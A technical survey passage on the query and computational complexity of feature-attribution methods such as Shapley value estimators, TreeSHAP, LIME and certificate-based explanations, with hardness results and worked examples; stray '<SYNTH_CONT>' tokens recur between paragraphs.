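A short program that calls the model can take impractically long to run. Ten lines of code can compute exact Shapley values by going through every mask, querying $f$ on each altered input and adding up the weighted outputs. This is a very short description as measured by $K^f$, but the program makes 1,048,576 queries for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. At a millisecond per query, it takes about 17 minutes for 20 features and far longer than the age of the universe for 100.

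### Exact values need every mask

If we know nothing about $f$ in advance, no cleverer program can skip even one mask. When we collect the terms of the Shapley formula, the output on mask $S$ counts toward $\phi_i$ with weight

$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad -\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\ \text{ if } i \notin S.$$

Every mask's output has a nonzero weight in each feature's Shapley value. If an explainer skips one mask, two models that differ only on that mask will give the same answers to all its queries. Their Shapley values differ, so the explainer must be wrong about at least one of them. This is true even if the explainer chooses each mask based on earlier answers.

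Most of the weights are tiny, however. With 20 features, a mask that keeps ten of them has a weight of about one in 1.8 million. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, getting that one output wrong changes each attribution by less than a millionth. Approximating the attributions can take far fewer queries than computing them exactly.

### Averaging over random orderings

A Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which features can arrive, so we can estimate it by drawing $N$ orders at random and averaging over those. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true mean, then gives

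$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives bounds of this kind for cases where the range or variance of the contributions is known. For 20 features, we add the failure probabilities of the 20 estimates. To be 95% sure that every attribution is within $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of its exact value, we need $40e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2} \le 0.05$, which takes about 5,350 orderings. Each ordering passes through 21 masks, but the first and last are always the same, so it requires 19 new queries. The total is roughly 100,000 queries, a tenth of the number needed for the exact values.

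That covers a single baseline. For interventional Shapley values, we can draw a new baseline row from the dataset for each ordering, which adds only one query per ordering.

With 100 features, the same guarantee takes about 660,000 queries instead of $10^{30}$. With 16 features or fewer, running all the masks takes fewer queries.

If 20 attributions add up to −0.4, they average −0.02 each, so an error of 0.05 could reverse the sign of most of them. Cutting the error to 0.005 takes 100 times as many orderings, or about 10 million queries, which is ten times as many as computing the exact values takes. A quarter of the orderings are enough if adding a feature is known never to lower the output, because contributions then lie between 0 and 1.

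### Getting more out of each query

In a random ordering, each query helps to estimate only two attributions, those of the feature just added and the feature added next. KernelSHAP's regression uses every query to estimate all the attributions at once. But early convergence proofs for KernelSHAP, such as the one in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), did not establish how many queries it needs.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how the masks are drawn and proved a bound for finite numbers of queries. In statistics, the leverage score of a data point measures how much a regression depends on it. Musco and Witter found that a mask's leverage score in KernelSHAP's regression is one divided by the number of masks that keep the same number of features. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks the number of features to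 keep uniformly at random from 1 to $d-1$, then a random mask of that size. With 20 features, KernelSHAP instead draws one-feature masks about five times as often as ten-feature masks.

With on the order of $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ queries, the surrogate's weighted squared error is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability $1-\delta$. Musco and Witter convert this into a bound on the attributions themselves:

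$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the squared error of the best linear surrogate divided by the squared size of the part of the output that its weights account for. If the model is linear in the mask, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimates are exact. Reaching the same accuracy takes more queries when the features interact more, which Musco and Witter also observed in their experiments.

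Musco and Witter tested the method on tree models, for which a specialised algorithm computes the exact values. With ten queries per feature on the Communities dataset, the average squared error was 1.4% of the squared length of the attribution vector, compared with 2.3% for the optimised KernelSHAP in the public SHAP library. Taking the square root, 1.4% corresponds to an error about 12% as large as the attributions. They note that a 2025 framework by Tyler Chen and colleagues now also gives KernelSHAP guarantees for finite numbers of queries.

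Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound with all its constants, so we can put numbers into it. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the model's output. To keep the Euclidean error of the whole list below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, their sampler needs at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,D^*M^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

queries. For Shapley values, $D^*$ works out at about 6.2 with 20 features and never exceeds $\pi^2$, or about 9.9. Subtracting 1/2 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged, so for outputs between 0 and 1 we can take $M = 1/2$. The table compares this with the other methods for 20 features and 95% confidence.

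| Method | Guarantee | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| All masks | exact | 1,048,576 |
| Random orderings | each attribution within 0.05 | 101,600 |
| Random orderings | Euclidean error of the list at most 0.05 | 2.0 million |
| Li and colleagues | Euclidean error of the list at most 0.05 | 182,000 |

Earlier proofs bounded each attribution separately and then added up the chances of failure, as in the calculation for random orderings. Li and colleagues avoid this by applying one inequality to all the attributions as a single vector.

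These bounds must hold for the worst possible model, and estimators do better on real models. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, with roughly 100 queries per feature. On crime data with 101 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 for random orderings, 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 0.13 for the paper's own method, OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank, though other methods beat it on some tasks.

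Some estimators fit a more flexible surrogate, such as an ensemble of trees, and report the surrogate's exact Shapley values. If the surrogate can't represent the model exactly, the estimates may converge to the wrong values however many queries they use. The estimates from OddSHAP and *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds products of features to KernelSHAP's regression, do reach the true values as the sample grows to include all masks.

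LIME also needs enough queries to give a stable answer. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on the same breast cancer case, with 1,000 samples per run, and selecting the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. According to *GLIME* (2023), one reason is that common settings of the kernel width $\sigma$ give most samples almost no weight because they are far from the input. A run with 1,000 queries may therefore effectively use far fewer.

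### When only a few interactions matter

If the outputs have a simple structure, an explainer can recover much more than one number per feature. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Methods that score each word separately miss the double negative in "never fails".

SPEX uses the fact that any function of a mask is a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each set of features. There are $2^d$ weights, but Kang and colleagues find that only a few are large for language models. SPEX designs its masks so that the weights fall into 256 groups and it can compute each group's total from the outputs. Since large weights are rare, many groups contain just one large weight. To find which set of features that weight belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with shifted masks. Each shift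 either flips the weight's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on the set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code allows for some mistakes in the signs.

With 100 features this takes about 20,000 queries, and going from 100 features to 1,000 raises the number by only about half. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by another factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of features interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too. Ensembles of decision trees capture such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits one to the model's masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees.

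Unlike the Shapley estimators, SPEX has no proof. Kang and colleagues leave the theory to future work and acknowledge that the method can fail when many weights matter. The parity of four features out of 100 is easy because it has only one weight and a constant. The method is hopeless for the lender who rejects a single sequence of 1,000 answers, because that model's weights are spread evenly over all $2^{1000}$ sets and each query that misses the rejected sequence rules out only one possible sequence.

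### Masking as a noisy channel

Karakaya and Ercetin study the minimum number of queries any method would need. They treat masking as communication over a noisy channel, where the message is a hidden list of $d$ weights, $\Phi$, only $k$ of which are nonzero. Each query submits a mask $z$ and returns the sum of the weights that the mask keeps, plus noise. After $T$ queries, the explainer must identify the $k$ features with nonzero weights.

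If every set of $k$ features is equally likely, picking out the right one takes $H = \log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits, called the entropy of the explanation. The capacity $C$ is the most information about $\Phi$ that one query can provide on average. When the weights and the noise both follow bell curves, a query provides

$$\frac12 \log_2\Bigl(1 + \frac{V}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)$$

bits, where $V$ is the variance of the sum of the kept weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

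Karakaya and Ercetin state two theorems. In the first, a "strong converse", if an explanation needs more than $C$ bits per query ($H/T > C$), every method's probability of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as $T$ grows. In the second, an "achievability" theorem, if $H/T < C$, the best possible decoder's probability of error approaches zero.

The second theorem is false as stated, because $C$ counts information about how large the weights are as well as which ones are nonzero. Suppose only one feature matters, its weight follows a standard normal distribution, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. A query that keeps every feature provides 3.3 bits about the size of the weight but none about which feature it belongs to. Now take $4^T$ features and $T$ queries. Identifying the right feature requires two bits per query, which is below capacity. But each feature is either present or absent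 in each of the $T$ masks, so only $2^T$ patterns are possible. On average, $2^T$ features share each pattern, and no decoder can distinguish features that have the same pattern.

The strong converse doesn't have this problem, since counting extra information only makes an impossibility result weaker.

In their main experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin used 12 features, two of them relevant, and noise of 0.1. The relevant pair could be any of 66, so the entropy is about 6 bits. They compared three decoders on the same simulated queries. An exhaustive search over all pairs began to succeed after a handful of queries, about when the estimated information passed 6 bits. Lasso, which LIME uses to select features, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most. This is good evidence that the standard regressions waste information when few features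 matter.

The experiments on images are harder to interpret. Karakaya and Ercetin used a photograph of an astronaut and, in place of a real model, a simple function that summed the brightness of the face and added noise. With 800 queries, the heatmap highlighted the face when they divided the image into about 60 patches, but not when they treated some 10,000 pixels separately. With 300 queries, the heatmap was accurate for well under 150 patches and useless by about 300. They take this to confirm the information limit. But they describe the decoder as ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. With 300 queries and more than 300 patches, it has more unknowns than equations, so we would expect it to fail whatever the capacity. A later test with Lasso fits the theory better, since accuracy dropped once the entropy exceeded the estimated information.

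A bigger problem is that most models LIME and SHAP explain have no noise, so the same input always gives the same output. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the capacity in the formula grows without limit, and the minimum number of queries it implies falls toward zero. A single query can be enough if, for example, each of 12 features contributes either nothing or its own power of ten (0.1, 0.01 and so on), because the digits of the output with every feature present show which features contribute.

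Each query still reveals at most as many bits as the model's output contains, which is 32 for a 32-bit number and one for a yes/no label. Suppose 100 pixels out of 10,000 matter. Identifying them takes about 803 bits, so a model that returns only labels must be queried more than 800 times. With 32-bit outputs, counting bits rules out only budgets below 26 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin reintroduce noise by treating the model's departures from linearity as random. They correctly describe the result as a lower bound on capacity, but proving that an explanation is impossible requires an upper bound. If the estimate is 1 bit per query and the true capacity is 10, an explanation that needs 5 bits per query would wrongly appear impossible.

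In one experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin set the noise to zero and added interactions between features through a fixed matrix. Because Lasso and ridge regression both kept making errors, they concluded that the queries carried too little information. However, a decoder that knew the matrix could subtract the interactions exactly, leaving a linear problem without noise. The experiment is therefore evidence about linear regression, not about what the queries could reveal.

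### Short explanations with a provable query bound

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) explain a yes/no prediction with a certificate rather than a list of weights. A certificate is a set of features such that, if we keep the applicant's values for those features and choose the rest at random, the prediction stays the same with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

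Anchors, a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, builds a certificate by repeatedly adding the feature that most increases the probability that the prediction stays the same when the chosen features are fixed. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail when the model outputs the parity of two of its $d$ features. Fixing either of the two alone leaves both outputs equally likely, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. Anchors therefore cannot distinguish the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, and may add all $d-2$ irrelevant features.

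Blanc and colleagues choose features by noise sensitivity, the chance that the output changes when we redraw each feature at random with a small probability $p$. For the parity of two features and $p = 0.1$, this chance is 0.095. Fixing a relevant feature lowers it to 0.05, and fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so their algorithm finds the right features one at a time. In effect, it follows a single path through a huge decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest. At the end, it checks the certificate with fresh queries.

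They prove that the number of queries is at most a polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the model's average certificate size, where $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. The certificate's size has a similar bound that doesn't depend on $d$. But if the average certificate has two features and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the bound from the proof allows a certificate of around $10^{58}$ features, ignoring constants. The theorem is valuable because it rules out exponential growth, but its bounds are too large to use for setting a query budget.

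The proof also assumes that features are binary and that every combination is equally likely, which isn't true of real applicants' records. It guarantees success only on most inputs. For the lender who rejects one sequence of 1,000 answers, almost every applicant has a certificate of size one, since a single answer that differs from the sequence guarantees approval, but the rejected applicant's certificate needs all 1,000 answers. The algorithm can fail for that applicant, who is the one most likely to ask for an explanation, and still satisfy the theorem. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) studies a stricter version of the problem, in which every input has an exact certificate of at most $k$ features and the algorithm must find one for whichever input it receives.

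### Accurate attributions, inaccurate surrogates

When the final check succeeds, Blanc and colleagues guarantee fidelity, meaning that the prediction rarely changes within the region the certificate describes. The bounds for Shapley values guarantee only the accuracy of the estimates, and even the surrogate built from the true values may match the model poorly.

Fumagalli and colleagues show how much exact Shapley values leave out. They split the model's output on each mask into an odd part and an even part. The odd part is half the difference between that output and the output on the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removes. The even part is half the sum of the two outputs. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. AND, OR and the average of two features get the same attributions because they have the same odd part. Parity with an even number of features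 has no odd part, because a mask and its opposite always give the same output.

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both measure how well a surrogate matches the model with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always returns the model's average output. For the parity of 20 features, with all zeros as the baseline, the SHAP surrogate outputs 0 on every mask and has an $R^2$ of −1, even after all 1,048,576 queries. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's $R^2$ was also below zero in the earlier SPEX experiments on language models. A user can detect a poor fit by comparing the surrogate with the model on fresh masks, as Butler and colleagues did with 1,000 masks per input. Spending those queries on more precise Shapley values would not improve the fit.

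## How hard Shapley values are to compute

The query counts above apply when the explainer has access only to the model's outputs. A developer can also read the model's weights, which can make the masks unnecessary. If $f$ is linear, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. This takes one subtraction, one multiplication and no queries.

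Complexity analyses measure computing time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the model and the number of features. Theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of these quantities (polynomial time). Whether Shapley values are tractable depends on the kind of model, the version of SHAP and the distribution of the features.

### Shapley values contain a count

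The usual benchmark for hardness is counting how many inputs make a logical formula over yes/no features true. This is the standard problem for the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also let us count those inputs in polynomial time. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most theorists believe none exists. It would also solve every problem in NP, because deciding whether any input makes the formula true is NP-complete, and the answer is yes exactly when the count isn't zero.

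Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, use an example to show how SHAP is connected to counting. A conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and also has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. Each of the four features is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. For a paper that has everything except the deep result, the SHAP values are 23/64 for following the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing deep result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications.

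These add up to 11/16, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. The average must therefore be 1 − 11/16 = 5/16, and the conference accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers. For any yes/no model with $d$ binary features,

$$\#\{\text{accepted inputs}\} = 2^d\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the SHAP values when all inputs are equally likely. Anyone who can compute SHAP values quickly for arbitrary formulas can therefore count quickly, which makes the problem #P-hard.

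### No harder than the average output

The same argument shows that computing SHAP values is at least as hard as computing the model's average output. Conversely, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, a fast way to compute averages gives a fast way to compute SHAP values.

Take a yes/no feature $i$ and fix it at 1. Let $v_k$ be the sum of the value function over all sets of $k$ known features chosen from the other $n$. There may be an astronomical number of such sets, but there are only $n+1$ sums. To find them, we change the distribution of the data. Each of the $n$ features now takes the applicant's value with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise we draw it as before. The chance that we fix exactly the features in a particular set of size $k$ is $z^k/(1+z)^n$, so the average output becomes

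$$\mathbb{E}_z[f] = \frac{1}{(1+z)^n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k.$$

The features are still independent, so we can compute this average too. Multiplying it by $(1+z)^n$ gives a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the sums we want, and we can recover them from its values at $n+1$ different $z$. Doing the same with feature $i$ fixed at 0 gives everything else in the Shapley formula. With 20 features, this takes 40 averages per attribution, or 800 for all 20 attributions.

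How hard Shapley values are to compute for each type of model depends on how easily we can average the model's output. Every input to a decision tree ends in exactly one leaf, so the average is the sum of the leaves' values, each multiplied by the chance of reaching that leaf. For a forest that adds up its trees' outputs, we add up the trees' averages. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and additive tree ensembles as tractable. They prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with sigmoid activations.

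Shapley values are surprisingly hard to compute for logistic regression, which only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. One way to see the connection is to scale up the weights until the model outputs almost exactly 1 above some threshold and almost exactly 0 below it. The average output then gives the number of subsets whose sum is above the threshold. Comparing the counts for thresholds just below and just above half the total gives the number of equal splits.

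This hardness result is less of a problem in practice than in theory. It concerns the model's probabilities, and a user who explains the log-odds instead has a linear model and can use the one-line formula above. The hard cases also need weights with many digits. With 100 yes/no features and whole-number weights between −100 and 100, the weighted sum can take at most 10,001 values. A program can compute the probability of each value by adding one feature at a time, then use those probabilities to calculate the average output exactly.

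Arenas and colleagues extend the tractable cases to a large family of logical circuits that satisfy two conditions. The inputs to an AND gate may not share features, so the average of the AND is the product of their averages. The inputs to an OR gate may never both be true, so the average of the OR is the sum of their averages. The algorithm works up from the features to the output, storing at each gate one number for every count of known features. For a circuit with $|C|$ connections, it takes on the order of $|C|\,d^2$ arithmetic steps per attribution.

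Such circuits can be exponentially smaller than decision trees. A tree for the parity of 100 features needs $2^{100}$ leaves, but such a circuit needs about 600 AND and OR gates. Neither condition can be dropped, because every circuit has an equivalent without AND gates, which trivially satisfies one condition, and an equivalent without OR gates, which trivially satisfies the other.

### TreeSHAP

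Explaining tree ensembles is one of SHAP's most common uses, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm designed for them. At a split on a known feature, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's value. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Repeating this for every set of known features would take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead passes through the tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. It tracks the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them.

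For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, TreeSHAP's running time is of order $TLD^2$. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a running time of order $TLd\,2^d$ for the direct method, which goes through every subset of the $d$ features. With 1,000 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, and 20 features, TreeSHAP takes about 2.3 million steps and the direct method about 1.3 trillion, ignoring constants.

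Later algorithms are faster still. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) replaces $D^2$ with $D$, although *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes it as numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a 15- to 30-fold speedup over the standard SHAP software on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values under its own definition of a missing feature, which is neither the interventional nor the conditional one. Suppose we have 100 records with two yes/no features, of which 45 are (1, 1), 45 are (0, 0), 5 are (1, 0) and 5 are (0, 1). Two trees both compute AND correctly on every input, but the first checks feature 1 first and the second checks feature 2 first. At (1, 1), TreeSHAP's attributions are (0.475, 0.075) for the first tree and (0.075, 0.475) for the second. The interventional and conditional values are both (0.275, 0.275) for either tree.

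The discrepancy comes from the order of the splits. In the tree that starts with feature 1, if feature 2 is missing, the algorithm uses its frequency among records where feature 1 is 1, which is 90%. If feature 1 is missing, the algorithm uses its frequency among all records, which is 50%, even when feature 2 is known to be 1.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* acknowledges this inconsistency and notes that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is efficient. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) computes interventional values for trees from a background dataset in linear time, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* points out that the preprocessing grows exponentially with tree depth.

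Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional Shapley values over a dataset is #P-hard, even for a model that returns one of its features. Averaging a model over a dataset takes one pass through the rows, but each set of known features has its own group of matching rows, and there is no known shortcut for adding up the results over all $2^d$ sets. They conclude that TreeSHAP cannot be modified to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

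### How the version of SHAP changes the answer

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these differences for independent features, features distributed as they are in a dataset, and features generated by a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states produces one feature after another. Hidden Markov models include the other two as special cases. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP.

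| Model | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that add up outputs | polynomial | polynomial for all three distributions | polynomial if features are independent, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | hard | hard | hard |

Combining trees by majority vote can make Shapley values much harder to compute. Suppose a formula consists of $m$ conditions that must all hold. For each condition, we build a small tree that votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature equals 1. We then add $m-1$ trees that always vote no, so the ensemble outputs yes only if all $m$ conditions hold and the extra feature is 1. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros baseline, masking different sets of features produces every possible input, so the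 extra feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when some input satisfies the formula. The Shapley values would be easy to compute if the ensemble output the share of yes votes instead of the majority vote.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that parallel computing can speed up the easy cases. They convert trees, additive ensembles and linear models into tensor trains, which are chains of small tables whose product gives the model's output. With enough processors, the time needed to compute interventional Shapley values then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, computing these values is #P-hard.

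They also examine what makes neural networks hard, using binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. The problem is hard even with one hidden layer, because each hidden neuron can check one condition of a formula. If the width is fixed, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time at any depth. Their conversion takes time proportional to $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of active inputs a neuron needs to fire. With $R = 10$, this factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and $10^{50}$ for a width of 50, so the result helps only with very narrow networks.

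### Hard to compute exactly, easy to estimate

These hardness results are compatible with the previous section's sampling bound because they concern much greater precision. Under that bound, about 100,000 queries put all 20 attributions within 0.05 of their exact values for any model with outputs between 0 and 1. To recover the number of accepted inputs for a model with 100 features, the sum of the attributions must be correct to within $2^{-101}$, or about $4\times 10^{-31}$. The number of random orderings needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so sampling to that accuracy would take more than $10^{60}$ orderings.

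Approximating SHAP values can be harder if the permitted error is a percentage of the true value. Arenas and colleagues study formulas made of alternatives, such as "high income and low debt, or owns a house and is over 40". Efficient algorithms can estimate how many inputs satisfy such a formula to within any chosen percentage error. But no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can guarantee even a 99% error bound for the formula's SHAP values, unless NP equals RP, a class that most theorists believe is smaller.

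The proof adds a new feature $y$ to the formula as one more alternative, so that $y = 1$ is enough for acceptance. If the original formula accepts every input, $y$ contributes nothing and its SHAP value is zero. Otherwise, its SHAP value at $y = 1$ is positive. An algorithm guaranteed to be within some percentage of the true value must return exactly zero when that value is zero, so it has to distinguish the two cases. This amounts to deciding whether the original formula accepts every input, which is coNP-complete for such formulas.

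The positive value can be extremely small. Suppose a lender approves anyone who ticks at least one of 101 boxes, and an applicant ticks them all. If all combinations of ticks are equally likely, each box has a SHAP value of about $4\times 10^{-33}$. An estimate of zero has a relative error of 100%, but the difference is too small to matter to any user. Arenas and colleagues extend the result to formulas with no negations and at most two features per alternative. The values in those hard cases are exponentially small but not zero.

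Deciding which of two features has the higher SHAP value is also provably hard. This matters more to users, who often read only the ranking. Sampling can still order features whose values are far enough apart. If each estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, two features will be in the right order when their values differ by more than 0.1. Sampling can't reliably order features with nearly equal values, so the lower half of a long ranking may be mostly noise.

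Conditional values are harder to estimate efficiently, because the dataset may have no rows that match the applicant. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on the exact interventional values as an alternative to sampling.

### When global explanations are easier than local ones

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global explanations by computing time, for yes/no models with yes/no features. It does not cover LIME, SHAP or surrogates on a ball. Its local explanation is a sufficient set, a certificate like those in the previous section, which holds whatever values the other features take. A global explanation is a single set that is sufficient for every input.

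For AND at (0, 0), either feature alone is locally sufficient because a single 0 makes the output 0. The only globally sufficient set contains both features.

The table gives the complexity of each task, with the local version before the slash and the global version after it. "P" means the task can be solved in polynomial time. NP-complete problems involve deciding whether some solution exists, and coNP-complete problems involve deciding whether a statement holds in every case. Theorists believe "Level 2" problems are harder still, and would take more than polynomial time even if any NP question could be answered in one step.

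| Task (local / global) | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | P / P | P / coNP | coNP / coNP |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP / P | P / coNP | level 2 / coNP |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | coNP / P | coNP / coNP | level 2 / coNP |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | P / P | P / P | P / coNP |
| Count how often a set preserves the prediction | P / P | #P / #P | #P / #P |

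For linear classifiers, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier locally than globally. For a single prediction, we know each feature's contribution, so we can add features in order from the largest contribution down until the rest can't reverse the outcome. Globally, a feature with a nonzero weight may never matter. If a lender approves whenever $4a + 4b + c \ge 8$, the feature $c$ can't change any decision, because approval depends only on having both $a$ and $b$. Detecting such features in general is coNP-complete.

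For decision trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find globally than for a single prediction. A single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and any of them may be the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global set, so an algorithm can find it by checking the features in any order and discarding each one if the rest remain sufficient.

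This set is unique because it contains exactly the features the model ever uses. That makes the global task easier, but the answer is much less informative. For the lender who rejects only one sequence of 1,000 answers, the global explanation lists all 1,000 questions, while a single answer is enough to explain the decision for almost any applicant. So the result doesn't imply that a neural network is easier to understand as a whole than one prediction at a time, and it doesn't bear directly on Rao's comparison of description lengths.

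The practice of ranking models by how hard such tasks are goes back to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Barceló and colleagues. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about individual predictions are easier to answer for it. By this standard, linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks, as is commonly believed, but neither of the two is clearly more interpretable than the other. They also find signs that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz found that width matters more than depth for SHAP on binarized networks, so the ranking depends on the question asked.

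### Exact values can still mislead

A model's SHAP values can be easy to compute but reveal very little about the model. The circuit for the parity of 100 features satisfies both of Arenas and colleagues' conditions, so their algorithm computes its SHAP values exactly, in around 13 million steps per feature. If all inputs are equally likely, every feature of the all-ones input gets a SHAP value of −0.005, although changing any one of them would flip the output.

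## What an explanation lets its reader infer about the model

Even exact SHAP values can reveal very little about a model, for example when the model computes parity. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation of one prediction narrows down what the model could be. This depends on what the reader already knew, so they start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels.

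The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every function in the class with a different output at $x_0$, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation at $x_0$, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

An explanation can rule out some functions and still tell its reader little about the model. A decision tree's output, for example, is flat except at its thresholds, so its slope at $x_0$ is almost always zero. Learning that the slope is zero rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at $x_0$ and does not help the reader distinguish among the rest. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

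### How well a class can fit coin tosses

They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory. Draw $n$ inputs from the data, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for the function in the class that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $x_i$, and "sup" means the highest value that functions in the class can reach or approach. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match every labelling has complexity 1. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because one fixed function agrees with coin tosses no better than chance. With two inputs, the constant functions match the labels perfectly when both tosses agree and score 0 otherwise, so their complexity is 1/2.

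SHAP can be highly informative by this standard. Take two yes/no features, let all four inputs be equally likely, and suppose the reader knows only that outputs lie between 0 and 1. For AND at (1, 1), averaging over all four inputs as baselines gives each feature a SHAP value of 3/8. The values sum to 3/4, so the average output must be 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The output of 1 at (1, 1) is enough to produce that average, so the other three outputs must be 0, and the reader can conclude that the function is AND. OR gets 1/8 per feature and the average of the two features gets 1/4 per feature, although all three functions had the same attributions when (0, 0) was the only baseline.

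Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative whenever the reader knows that the model is constant on each cell of a particular grid, provided that the number of sampled inputs, $n$, is at least the number of cells minus one. For 20 yes/no features, this condition requires more than a million sampled inputs.

### Slopes at a single point

The simplest local explanation is the gradient, the list of the model's slopes at $x_0$. Together with the prediction, the gradient completely determines the model if the reader knows that the model is linear, but it is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable.

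To see why, take any differentiable function that agrees with the prediction and fits the coin-toss labels well. With probability 1, none of the $n$ sampled inputs is exactly $x_0$, so some ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can change the function inside this ball so that its slopes at $x_0$ match the explanation, without changing its output on any sampled input. So $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ fits the labels just as well as $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

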